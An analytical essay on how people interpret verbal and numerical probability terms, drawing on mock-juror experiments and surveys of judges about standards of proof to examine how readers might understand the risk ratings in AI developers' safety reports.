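# Verbal and numerical probability: what mock-juror experiments suggest about reading AI risk reports

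## What standards of proof and probability words are meant to do

Probability words, such as "unlikely", "very likely" or "remote", express how likely something is. Doctors use them to warn patients about side effects, and climate scientists use them to grade their findings. Courts use a related idea, the standard of proof, which is how sure a judge or jury must be before deciding for the side that has to prove its case. More recently, AI developers have begun to describe the danger from their own systems in similar words, often without numbers. Writers who use these words rely on readers to understand roughly the likelihood they meant. But two readers could both accept a developer's conclusion that a system poses "very low risk" even if one takes it to mean a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.

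In a risk report, an AI developer or an outside assessor states how much risk of serious harm an AI system poses. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, issues these reports under its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Internal experts draft one every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it. In some cases outside reviewers then publish a commentary, in which they must state whether they disagree with any of the key claims. Anthropic issued its first report under this policy in February 2026. An earlier pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), described one risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks. Here, "the evaluation team" means the people who test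 a system or who write or review its risk report, whether they work inside or outside the company.

### The three legal standards

American courts use three main standards of proof to decide trials. *Preponderance of the evidence*, the ordinary civil standard, requires that a claim be more likely true than not. *Clear and convincing evidence* is an intermediate standard for civil cases in which more than money is at stake, such as fraud claims or the termination of parental rights. *Beyond a reasonable doubt*, the most demanding standard, applies in criminal cases. The gap between the civil and criminal standards can decide a case. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, but he later lost a civil suit that the victims' families brought over the same killings.

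In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute over money, the parties share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of it. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital, and he argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court reasoned that he had more to lose from a mistake than the state did, so a preponderance of the evidence was not enough. But psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Court therefore required at least clear and convincing evidence.

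Judges explain these standards to juries in words. In the District of Columbia, they tell jurors that they have a reasonable doubt if they cannot say they are "firmly convinced" of guilt. Maryland judges tell jurors that the proof must give them a belief they would act on "without reservation" in an important matter of their own. Some courts decline to define reasonable doubt, reasoning that jurors already know what it means. Legal probabilists, who interpret the standards as levels of probability, have been more willing to give numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists typical proposals: above 0.5 for a preponderance, around 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and above 0.95 for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

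In 1979 the justices could find no study comparing how juries, "real or mock", applied all three standards. They guessed that people understand the difference between the civil and criminal standards better than they understand where the intermediate one lies. Psychologists have since used mock-juror experiments to study whether jurors take the three phrases to mean three different levels of proof. Researchers recruit students or adults eligible for jury service, show them the evidence from a staged or written trial, and give different groups different instructions on the standard of proof. The participants then return verdicts, alone or after deliberating together. Because every group sees the same evidence, a difference in verdicts between groups can be attributed to the instructions. In the experiments that *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveys, numerical instructions moved verdicts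 in the expected direction, while verbal ones had mixed effects.

### A threshold from the costs of error

Legal probabilists can derive the figures they propose from a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, so the figures need not be arbitrary.

Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, given the evidence. A jury that convicts is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a jury that acquits is wrong with probability p. Writing C for the cost of a mistake, the expected cost of convicting is (1 − p) × C(false conviction), and the expected cost of acquitting is p × C(false acquittal). Convicting is the less costly choice when p is above the threshold

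p* = C(false conviction) / (C(false conviction) + C(false acquittal)).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape" than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, then p* = 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91. Equal costs give 0.5, the civil standard. One can also run the formula backwards. A threshold of 0.75 implies that one error is three times as bad as the other, and a threshold of 0.95 implies nineteen times. (A fuller version also counts the benefits of correct verdicts, in which case each C becomes the difference in value between getting a defendant of that kind right and getting him wrong.)

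DeKay, in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), shows that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how many defendants are guilty and on how well juries can tell them from the innocent. A threshold of 0.91 therefore does not guarantee that ten guilty people will go free for every innocent person convicted. If 1,000 defendants are each guilty with probability 0.95 on the evidence, a jury applying that threshold convicts them all and should expect about 50 wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals, the reverse of what Blackstone wanted. His ratio yields the 0.91 threshold only if it means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

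Scholars also disagree about whether the harm done by wrong verdicts should set the standard at all. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the criminal standard fails to account for the people whom wrongly acquitted offenders go on to harm, and at one point he suggested a threshold of about 65 per cent. By the formula, that makes a false conviction a little less than twice as bad as a false acquittal. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), replies that this reasoning sets no lower limit on the standard, because in a dangerous enough society it would justify imprisoning people on reasonable suspicion. He would consider the expected consequences of punishment only after a court has fairly found that the person deserves it, and he ties the criminal standard to full belief in guilt. Günther, in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (2026), defends basing the standard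 on the harm of errors and derives a threshold of belief for a guilty finding from what he calls expected justice costs.

If Ross is right, "beyond a reasonable doubt" does not mean a probability of 0.91, and a judge who gave jurors that figure would be replacing the standard, even if verdicts became much more uniform. Laurence Tribe, a law professor, raised a related worry in 1971, that jurors given formulas would come to see their role as mechanical and forget its humanizing function.

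A decision about releasing an AI system is simpler in this respect because nobody stands accused, and the same formula applies easily. Suppose a developer thinks that releasing a dangerous system would be 999 times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one. The developer should then hold the system back whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + 999), or one in a thousand. The reader who took "very low" to mean 1 in 100 should object to the release, and the reader who took it to mean 1 in 100,000 should approve it, though both accepted the same sentence. If releasing a dangerous system were only 9 times as bad, the threshold would rise to one in ten and both readers should approve. Readers who attach different numbers to a word can still agree on what to do if their numbers fall on the same side of the threshold, but they cannot tell from the word alone whether this is the case.

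### Spread, discrimination and calibration

A numerical anchor is a number or range that defines a probability word or a standard, such as a rule that "very low" means below 1 per cent. People who recommend anchors often say that they would make judgements more consistent or more accurate, but this conflates three properties that do not always occur together.

*Spread* is how much people differ in the numbers they attach to the same word. *Discrimination* is whether people judge or decide differently when the stated level differs. A jury pool that convicts equally often under the civil and criminal standards shows no discrimination. *Calibration* is whether events given a probability of x happen about x of the time.

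An invented case shows how they differ. Three teams of three people each read 200 risk reports. Half of the reports describe the chance of an incident as "very low" and half as "moderate". Each reader writes down the probability that each term conveys. Over the following year, incidents occur with 2 of the 100 systems rated "very low" and 22 of the 100 rated "moderate".

| Readers | "Very low" (2 in 100 had incidents) | "Moderate" (22 in 100 had incidents) |
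|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% | 1%, 1%, 2% |
| Team B | 12%, 12%, 12% | 12%, 12%, 12% |
| Team C | 0.1%, 2%, 10% | 5%, 22%, 60% |

Team A's members agree closely and distinguish the two words clearly, but they are badly calibrated, with estimates ten to just over twenty times too low. An observer who saw only that agreement might well trust this team most.

Team B has no spread and perfect calibration, because its members all gave 12 per cent to each of 200 systems and 24 of those systems had incidents. But they gave the same number whether a report said "very low" or "moderate". Team C's members all give different numbers for the two terms, and one member is exactly right about both. However, their numbers for "very low" differ by a factor of a hundred, so the answer a manager gets depends heavily on which member they ask.

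If every team is told that "very low" means below 1 per cent, Team C's numbers for that term will move closer together, and Team B will have a reason to separate the two words. Nothing changes for Team A, whose readers were already below 1 per cent. The anchor does not fix calibration, however. Two per cent of the "very low" systems had incidents, so any reader who follows the anchor will underestimate the risk. The people who chose the term made that error, and readers cannot correct it by agreeing on what the term means. But the anchor makes the error easier to catch, because a count of incidents can be checked against "below 1 per cent" much more clearly than against "very low".

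For this reason, a finding about one property is weak evidence about the others. A mock-juror experiment that compares verdicts across instructions measures discrimination. A survey in which judges put a percentage on reasonable doubt measures spread. Neither can show calibration, because that requires knowing what really happened, and a trial invented for an experiment has no real events to check the verdicts against.

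### Likelihood, confidence and expected harm

Two further distinctions affect what an anchor should be attached to.

*Likelihood* is how probable an event is. *Confidence*, as the word is used here, is how well founded the estimate of that probability is thought to be. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads can put the chance of heads at one half with high confidence. Someone who has been told only that a coin may be bent, without being told which way, may also say one half, with very little. The two people give the same number and would react quite differently to ten heads in a row. (The justices in *Addington* wrote of the "degree of confidence" a fact-finder should have, but they meant how sure the fact-finder must be of the conclusion, which is closer to likelihood.)

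The same distinction arises in a well-known puzzle in legal philosophy. Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack and kill the only guard, and nothing else is known. Any prisoner picked at random is guilty with probability 0.99, which is above Blackstone's 0.91, but most people are reluctant to convict him. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the 0.99 lacks resilience, meaning that a single witness who saw this man standing aside would lower it sharply. Another is that a verdict needs reasonably complete evidence as well as a high probability. Some legal probabilists deal with incomplete evidence by lowering the probability of guilt, which keeps the threshold rule but no longer separates confidence from likelihood.

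Anthropic made a similar adjustment in its August 2026 risk report. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's argument pointed to a "very low" risk from the kinds of AI misbehaviour it covered, and the company raised this to "low" because of its uncertainty. This is cautious, but it means that one word reflects both the size of the risk and the company's uncertainty about it. A reader who sees only the rating cannot tell a well-studied risk that really is low from a poorly understood one that may be much smaller or much larger. Defining "low" as, say, 1 to 5 per cent would not help with that unless the company stated its confidence separately.

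*Expected harm* is the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million and a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $100 million have the same expected loss, $10,000, although the first is a hundred times as likely. In everyday English, "risk" can mean either the probability or the expected harm. One of Anthropic's risk reports has separate headings for the likelihood of an impact and its potential magnitude. According to thezvi, the August 2026 report instead defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards, and breaks it into the probability that a problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

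On that definition, "low risk" could describe a fairly likely problem that safeguards nearly always contain, or a very unlikely one that nothing would contain. A translation table, a published list of numerical ranges for probability words, would mislead a reader who applied it to such a phrase, because it would turn "low" into a percentage chance when the word rates an amount of harm.

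## Mock-juror experiments: verdicts under verbal and numerical instructions

The best-known experiments on numerical standards of proof appeared in 1985 in Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton's *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof*, published in *Law and Human Behavior*. In three laboratory experiments, participants acted as jurors in civil cases and decided whether to find for the plaintiff, the side that brings the claim and has to prove it. Kagehiro and Stanton varied which of three standards of proof the instructions named and how the instructions defined it. A legal definition explained the standard in the kind of language judges use. A quantified definition gave it as a probability: 51 per cent for a preponderance of the evidence, 71 per cent for clear and convincing evidence, and 91 per cent for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A combined version joined the legal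 definition and the number with the phrase "In other words".

Woody and Greene (2012), in *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages*, note that jurisdictions differ in which of the three standards they use to decide liability for punitive damages. Some use the criminal standard, even though the claim is civil. Courts award these damages to punish the defendant and not just to compensate the plaintiff.

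If participants understand the standards, plaintiffs should win less often as the standard becomes stricter. For example, if four jurors hear the same evidence and put the probability that the claim is true at 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, three of them should find for the plaintiff at a threshold of 51 per cent, two at 71 per cent and one at 91 per cent. Kagehiro and Stanton saw a decline of this kind when they gave the standards as numbers, but not when they gave only the legal definitions.

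The example also shows that the case has to be fairly close. If all four jurors had put the probability at 95 per cent, they would all have found for the plaintiff under every standard, however well they understood the instructions. An experiment can miss a real difference in understanding because its evidence is too strong or too weak.

### Why a number might work better than a phrase

Kagehiro returned to these results in a 1990 review for *Psychological Science*, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*. She attributed the success of the numbers to their familiar scale. Jurors know that percentages run from 0 to 100, so they can see that being 71 per cent sure is well above an even chance and well short of certainty. "Clear and convincing" is the middle standard, but a juror who hears only that phrase cannot tell that a stricter standard exists, and could reasonably take the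 phrase to mean near certainty.

Other explanations are possible. A number makes the task easier, because a juror can put a percentage on the claim and check whether it is high enough. A juror who reads "91 per cent" might also guess that the experimenters expect few verdicts for the plaintiff, and decide accordingly. Verdicts alone do not distinguish between these explanations, but only Kagehiro's implies that words would work just as well if they made clear where a standard lay in relation to the others. Michael Cicchini, a criminal defence lawyer, later tested this idea.

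The published accounts differ on whether the combined definitions had the intended effect. Kagehiro's review lists them among the definitions that did, but the abstract of the 1985 paper does not. Of the three kinds of definition, the combined one is closest to a company's risk report that keeps the words "very low" and adds a number. The 1985 experiments are therefore better evidence for replacing words with numbers than for printing the two together.

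### Later tests of numerical definitions

Woody and Greene ran the closest later test and got a different result. Their mock jurors read summaries of two personal injury trials and applied one of the three standards of proof, in either verbal or numerical form. Neither the standard nor its form changed the jurors' verdicts on liability.

This is the most direct evidence against the 1985 finding, because Woody and Greene tested the numbers themselves, but it does not show that Kagehiro and Stanton were wrong. The evidence in the two personal injury cases may have been too one-sided for a change of threshold to matter. Whether someone deserves punishment may also be harder to treat as a question of probability than whether an event took place. These explanations are guesses made after the fact, and the simplest reading is that numbers help in some cases and not in others.

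A University of Alabama study gives more support to numerical definitions. In *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 undergraduates read a transcript and decided whether the defendant had an intellectual disability, a finding that can rule out the death penalty in the United States. The instructions used one of the two civil standards, with or without a numerical definition. Both the standard and the presence of a number significantly affected the students' decisions. They also affected the percentages the students gave when asked what the standard meant.

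These two effects do not quite establish that numbers help people tell the standards apart. Adding a number might have an effect just by making everyone more willing to find a disability, by the same amount under both standards. If numbers help people distinguish the standards, the difference in how often they find a disability under each should be larger with numbers than without them. Statisticians call this an interaction, and 139 people divided among four conditions, about 35 in each, is a small sample for detecting one.

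Smith (2022), in *The beyond a reasonable doubt standard of proof*, reviews numerical definitions alongside other attempts to help jurors, such as simpler language and changes in trial procedure. She concludes that some of these methods have promising features. That is a fair description of the evidence for numbers, which comes from a few experiments that do not all agree.

### Verdicts under verbal instructions

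More researchers have studied the other half of the 1985 result, that verbal instructions failed to change verdicts. Cicchini and the psychologist Lawrence White thought the earlier studies were too old, small and unrepresentative to settle the matter, so they designed a larger one, reported in *Is Reasonable Doubt Self-Defining?* (White and Cicchini, 2019). Mock jurors in a criminal case received one of the three standards, with reasonable doubt left undefined, as it is in some courts. Conviction rates did not differ significantly between the three groups.

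White and Cicchini also asked participants how much of the evidence favoured the prosecution. Nearly all who convicted put it above 65 per cent, and nearly all who acquitted put it below 60 per cent, whichever standard they had received. Cicchini later wrote that 90 per cent of the mock jurors fitted this pattern (quoted in Townsend, 2021, *Reasonable Doubt About Reasonable Doubt Instructions*). White and Cicchini call this pattern the "60/65 rule" and suggest that jurors use their own rule of thumb instead of the instruction.

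The pattern fits that explanation, but it is weaker evidence about the threshold than it looks, because the share of the evidence that favours one side is not the probability of guilt. A juror might say that 65 per cent of the testimony favoured the prosecution and still feel almost sure of guilt because one piece was decisive. People also like to give consistent answers, so someone who has decided to convict is unlikely to describe the evidence as evenly balanced. These problems should affect all three groups in much the same way, so the similarity between the groups is more informative than the exact figures.

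Schwartz and Seaman (2013), in *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, found a similar result in a patent case. In *Microsoft v. i4i*, the Supreme Court had ruled that a challenger must prove a patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence, rejecting Microsoft's argument for the lower standard, preponderance of the evidence. It also allowed judges to tell jurors when the Patent Office had not considered the challenger's evidence. Mock jurors who received both instructions found the patent invalid at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of jurors who applied the preponderance standard. Microsoft may therefore have lost the argument about the standard but still obtained the verdicts it wanted. However, the remark about the Patent Office could itself have made jurors more willing to reject the patent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the phrase "clear and convincing".

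Robert MacCoun obtained the opposite result using only verbal instructions. In *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof* (MacCoun, 1984), 321 psychology students read the transcript of an invented car-theft trial while listening to a 38-minute recording of it. He had used pilot studies to adjust the evidence until the case was very close. Half the sessions used a reasonable doubt instruction, which described a doubt that would make a person "hesitate in the ordinary affairs of life". The others used a preponderance instruction, which required only "the greater weight of evidence". Before any discussion, 103 of the 173 students (59.5 per cent) under the preponderance instruction voted to convict, compared with 66 of the 148 (44.6 per cent) under reasonable doubt. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if the instructions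 had no effect.

So verbal instructions can lead jurors to apply the civil and criminal standards differently. MacCoun's instructions explained each standard at some length, whereas White and Cicchini left reasonable doubt undefined. MacCoun's case was also close enough for a moderate change in threshold to alter many verdicts. He compared only the lowest and highest standards, omitting the middle one, which the justices in *Addington* had expected people to find hardest to distinguish from the others.

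MacCoun's instructions changed students' verdicts but barely changed how probable they said guilt had to be before they would convict. On one scale, that threshold averaged 0.67 under reasonable doubt and 0.68 under a preponderance. The instructions may have changed how strong the evidence seemed, since students under the preponderance instruction rated guilt slightly more probable (0.56 against 0.51), though that difference was not statistically significant. Anyone who had collected only the thresholds would have concluded that the two instructions meant the same thing to the students.

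### Small changes in wording

Other experiments hold the standard fixed and change only how the instruction explains it. They show whether jurors respond to the wording at all, but they don't directly test whether people can tell one standard from another.

Wisconsin's model instruction on reasonable doubt ends by telling jurors "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". Defence lawyers have long objected that this lowers the burden of proof, and appeal courts have usually replied that it does no harm. Cicchini and White's *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* describes two experiments on the question. In the first, all the participants read about the same alleged sexual assault. Of the 100 who received a proper instruction on reasonable doubt, 16 per cent convicted, compared with 29 per cent of the 100 who received the same instruction with the sentence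 about truth added at the end. Another 98 received no instruction on reasonable doubt and convicted at the same rate as those told to search for the truth. The proper instruction therefore reduced convictions considerably in this case, and adding the sentence about truth removed that effect.

The second experiment gave 248 participants a different case with stronger evidence, and the added sentence again raised the conviction rate. Cicchini and White also asked these participants what the instruction meant. Those who had read the sentence about truth were nearly twice as likely to think they could convict despite a reasonable doubt. In both groups, people who held that mistaken belief convicted 2.5 times as often as people who did not.

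Colorado rewrote its model instruction in 2022 to clarify the standard of proof, adding the phrase "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* compares the new version with four others in a sample of 896 people. The Colorado wording produced the highest proportion of guilty verdicts in the sample, but the paper does not present this as a statistically significant difference. The wording did significantly increase jurors' confidence that the defendant was guilty, compared with an otherwise identical instruction that lacked the phrase. More than a third of the people who interpreted the phrase thought it gave the defence something to prove, so the revision may have made the standard less clear.

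But some differences in wording seem to have no effect. *An experimental exploration of reasonable doubt* (2023) asked people how much evidence they would need before convicting a defendant. Some read Wisconsin's definition of reasonable doubt, some read West Virginia's very different one, and some read no definition. All three groups behaved similarly. After further tests, the experimenters suggested that people arrive with their own idea of reasonable doubt and keep it whatever the instruction says.

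This is hard to reconcile with Cicchini and White's results, especially if the Wisconsin definition included the sentence about truth. The different tasks may explain the discrepancy. Cicchini and White's participants read testimony and gave a verdict, while participants in the 2023 experiment set a required level of evidence. Verdicts can change without a change in reported thresholds, as they did among MacCoun's students. On this reading, wording has some influence on jurors' verdicts in a particular case but very little on the level of proof they say they require. No single experiment has tested this explanation.

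### What "failed to separate" means

Many of these findings are differences that were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced a gap that size between the groups. Such a result does not show that the true gap is zero, or even small.

A small experiment can easily miss a real difference between standards. Suppose the true conviction rates under two standards are the ones MacCoun observed, 59.5 and 44.6 per cent. An experiment with 50 people in each group would have only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference at the 5 per cent level. The researchers would probably report that jurors had failed to tell the standards apart, although the true difference was 15 percentage points. They would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

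The range of differences the data allow is more informative. In MacCoun's experiment, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to about 26 points, so the effect of the instructions could have been slight or very large. A study that found no significant difference could support the claim that jurors treat the standards alike only if its interval were narrow, such as 3 points either side of zero. "Mock jurors did not reliably distinguish the standards" is a fair summary of the 1985 result for legal definitions, but a non-significant test cannot support the stronger claim that the standards meant the same thing to them.

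The comparison between words and numbers needs similar care. Imagine an experiment with 50 people in each of four conditions:

| Definition | Find for plaintiff, lower standard | Find for plaintiff, higher standard | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 60% | 46% | 14 points | 0.16 |
| Numerical | 64% | 42% | 22 points | 0.03 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two standards made no difference. This invented experiment gives hardly any reason to think that numerical definitions work better than verbal ones, even though only the numerical gap is significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The numerical gap is only 8 points wider than the verbal one, and in samples of this size a difference that large would often occur by chance (p is about 0.56). Claiming that numbers work better requires testing the difference between the two gaps directly.

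P-values are easy to misread in the other direction too. Cicchini and White conclude from a p-value of 0.028 in their first experiment on searching for the truth that they are "more than 97% certain" that the difference is real. That doesn't follow, because the p-value is how often a gap of at least 13 points would arise if the added sentence had no effect. The probability that the effect is real also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Their successful second experiment is better grounds for confidence than the p-value of the first.

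### Jurors who apply a different rule

*Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability* (Lariviere, 2015), a master's thesis from Saint Mary's University in Halifax, suggests that many people do not use the standard they are given, in which case defining it numerically cannot help them.

Her students read about a company that tested a rocket motor containing 100 ball bearings. One bearing failed, and nobody could tell where it had come from. The defendant had supplied 5, 50, 51 or 95 of the bearings, depending on the version, and the rest came from the company's own stock. The makers of both sets had equally good reputations, so the probability that the defendant had supplied the faulty bearing was 5, 50, 51 or 95 per cent. Lariviere told the students to hold the defendant liable if it was "more likely than not" that he had caused the damage. She did not give them the figure of 51 per cent,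 but the phrase leaves little room for interpretation. The correct verdict was "not liable" in the first two versions and "liable" in the other two.

| Bearings supplied by the defendant | Students | Found the defendant liable | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 85 | 44.7% | Not liable |
| 50 of 100 | 72 | 54.2% | Not liable |
| 51 of 100 | 94 | 60.6% | Liable |
| 95 of 100 | 103 | 65.0% | Liable |

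The students chose correctly 57.6 per cent of the time, only a little better than tossing a coin. Raising the probability from 5 to 95 per cent increased findings of liability by just 20 percentage points. Lariviere also varied the amount of money at stake, which made no significant difference.

The students' written explanations show where many of them went wrong. Only about a quarter said they had used the civil standard, and another quarter had required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The largest group, about 40 per cent, pointed out that the defendant had guaranteed his bearings, but ignored whose bearing had failed. A few others blamed the company for using the bearings at all, or thought the defendant should pay in proportion to the number he had supplied.

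Of the 90 students who said they had used the civil standard, 86 (95.6 per cent) gave the correct verdict. None of them held the defendant liable at 50 per cent, and 91.3 per cent did so at 51 per cent. Among the other 264 students, 44.7 per cent were correct. Lariviere concludes that students' willingness to use the standard mattered most. She may be right, but she classified students by explanations they wrote after deciding, and did not randomly assign them a rule to use. The 90 students may have been better at reasoning about probability, or more attentive.

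Replacing "more likely than not" with "at least 51 per cent" might have helped the students who demanded proof beyond a reasonable doubt, since the figure makes it hard to insist on a stricter standard. It would probably have done little for those who were thinking about the guarantee, because their mistake was answering a different question from the one Lariviere had asked. Training might correct that mistake. Lariviere reports that in an earlier experiment with her supervisor, Robert Konopasky, a tutorial on how to apply the civil standard significantly increased the number of correct verdicts.

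The thesis also has weaknesses. Lariviere began with 640 students and excluded 286, mostly because they said they had not answered as they would in a real trial. The case also resembles the puzzle of the prisoners in the yard, in which most people hesitate to blame someone on statistics alone. Some students who refused to hold the defendant liable when there was a 95 per cent chance that he had supplied the faulty bearing may have understood the standard but felt that a count of bearings was the wrong kind of evidence. That objection cannot explain the 44.7 per cent who held him liable when the chance was 1 in 20.

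### Defining each standard by comparison

If jurors struggle because a phrase heard alone gives them no sense of scale, a judge could provide one without using numbers. Cicchini proposes telling jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt is a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence, and higher even than clear and convincing evidence. He bases this on contrast effects, in which people judge the size of something partly by what they compare it with.

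He had already criticised a common alternative in *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt*. Many judges compare a reasonable doubt to one that would make a person hesitate in an important personal matter, and some give marriage as an example. But people often make important decisions on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. A California court observed that between 33 and 60 per cent of marriages end in divorce, and that even in important matters people usually act on a preponderance of the evidence. A juror who took the comparison seriously might apply something close to that civil standard.

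Cicchini tested his own proposal in *Reasonable Doubt and Relativity* (2019). Mock jurors read the same summary of a criminal trial and received either a simple instruction that left reasonable doubt undefined or one that placed it above the two civil standards. According to the passages Townsend reproduces, 32.6 per cent of the first group acquitted and 42.4 per cent of the second. Cicchini calls this a 30 per cent increase, which is correct in relative terms, and the absolute difference is about 10 percentage points. Jurors who received the comparison with the civil standards also needed to be more confident of guilt before a majority would convict.

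The p-value was 0.0496, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If a few jurors had voted differently, Cicchini would have found no significant difference, even though the evidence for his proposal would have been almost the same. The finding needs repeating with another case and a larger sample.

The experiment also doesn't show whether comparisons help jurors tell the standards apart, because every participant applied reasonable doubt. Cicchini showed that a comparison makes jurors somewhat stricter under that standard, the highest of the three. He would also need to test the middle and lowest standards, with the same kind of definition, to find out whether verdicts follow the intended order.

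Cicchini also did not test his ranking against a numerical definition. He compared it with giving jurors no definition, while Kagehiro and Stanton compared numerical definitions with legal ones. The studies also used different cases, decades apart, so comparing the sizes of their effects is little help in judging which method is better. The 1985 experiments did not include a verbal ranking, which would have been a good test of Kagehiro's explanation. If the numbers worked only because they showed jurors where each standard lay, a clear verbal ranking should have worked nearly as well.

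Unlike numbers, a ranking shows jurors only that one standard is higher than another, not by how much. The order would be the same if the three thresholds were 51, 52 and 53 per cent. This omission may matter less in court, where some judges and scholars think the criminal standard should not have a number. It is a more serious drawback for risk ratings, because someone who knows only that "very low" is below "low" cannot tell whether a system is safe enough to release.

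### Students, short cases and deliberation

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, who may differ from real jurors in education, age and patience. Lariviere's exclusions show how inattentive some participants can be. MacCoun recruited 452 students but had to exclude 131 because an early questionnaire gave 20 years as the minimum sentence for car theft instead of the maximum. Cicchini and White's 248 online participants were more varied, aged 19 to 73 and living in 42 states, but they read fewer than a thousand words of evidence. Real jurors may listen to witnesses for days and hear the judge explain the standard more than once.

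One advantage of a short written case is that little distracts participants from the instruction. If they ignore the standard even then, they may well ignore it in a longer trial. But their verdicts have no consequences, and a juror who could send someone to prison has much more reason to think about what "reasonable doubt" means than a student earning course credit.

The lack of deliberation is probably the greatest difference from a real trial. Jurors reach verdicts together, and one who understands the standard could explain it to the rest. MacCoun, unusually, collected both individual and group verdicts. After the students had voted alone, most discussed the case in groups of two to four, for about 12 minutes on average. Discussion made them more lenient. While 52.6 per cent of individuals had voted to convict, only 26 of the 87 groups (29.9 per cent) did, with 41 acquitting and 20 unable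 to agree. The instructions had a clear effect on the individual votes, but their effect on the group verdicts was not statistically significant.

MacCoun's counts do not show that discussion eliminates the difference between the standards. Among his four-person juries, 5 of the 26 under reasonable doubt convicted (19 per cent), compared with 13 of the 33 under a preponderance (39 per cent). This 20-point gap is larger than the 15-point gap among individuals, but it was not statistically significant because there were so few juries. The confidence interval runs from about 2 points in the unexpected direction to about 43 points in the expected one, so deliberation may weaken the effect of the instructions, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. Finding out would take several hundred mock juries, each requiring four people to produce one verdict.

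## Surveys: the numbers judges and jurors attach to legal standards

A verdict shows only that a juror's estimate of guilt fell above or below some threshold. In surveys, people state their thresholds directly, so researchers can measure how much those thresholds vary. This works well only if people know their own thresholds and report them accurately.

### What judges say

In the late 1960s the sociologist Rita Simon mailed a questionnaire to about 1,200 American judges, and about a third replied. She asked them to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a probability out of ten. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, report a mean of 8.9, but of the 347 judges who answered, 106 chose ten and 108 chose eight or lower.

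The judges' mean for a preponderance of the evidence was 6.1, and more than half of them chose 5.5. The scale had half-point steps, so a judge who thought the standard meant anything over an even chance had to choose between 5, which is too low, and 5.5, which is a little too high.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a later survey modelled on Simon's. Between December 2007 and April 2012, Seltzer, Canan and colleagues (2016) gave a form to 124 judges at training conferences, and nearly everyone they approached filled it in. All but three sat in state courts. The judges were a convenience sample, so they may not represent American judges in general. They marked each of six standards on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of five.

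| Standard | Typical use | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion | Brief police stop | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil verdict | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | 55.3% | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Civil verdict with more at stake | 73.4% | 10.6 |
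| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal verdict | 90.1% | 7.0 |

The standard deviation shows roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean. The judges agreed most about a preponderance and reasonable doubt, and least about the three standards that judges apply before trial, without a jury. Despite their legal training and regular practice, they had no shared idea of reasonable suspicion, which 22 per cent of them put at 20 per cent or lower and 40 per cent put above 50 per cent.

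The mean for reasonable doubt is close to Simon's 8.9 out of ten and to the 90.3 per cent that C.M.A. McCauliff found among federal judges in the early 1980s. Seltzer and colleagues conclude that judges' readings have been fairly stable, which is true of the mean, but low answers were less common in the later survey. About 14 per cent of its judges gave 80 per cent or less, compared with 31 per cent of Simon's. Judges may have come to agree more, or the two samples may have contained different kinds of judge.

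### Probable cause and a preponderance

The law treats probable cause as a lower standard than a preponderance, because police may arrest someone on evidence that would not win a civil case. The judges' mean figures for the two standards were only 4.7 percentage points apart. Seltzer and colleagues call the means nearly identical and say judges seem to conflate the standards.

The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. More importantly, two similar means do not show that individual judges equate the standards. About 81 per cent of the judges put a preponderance between 51 and 60 per cent, but their answers for probable cause ranged from below 20 per cent to above 90. If one judge says 30 per cent and another says 70, their average is 50, although neither thinks probable cause means an even chance.

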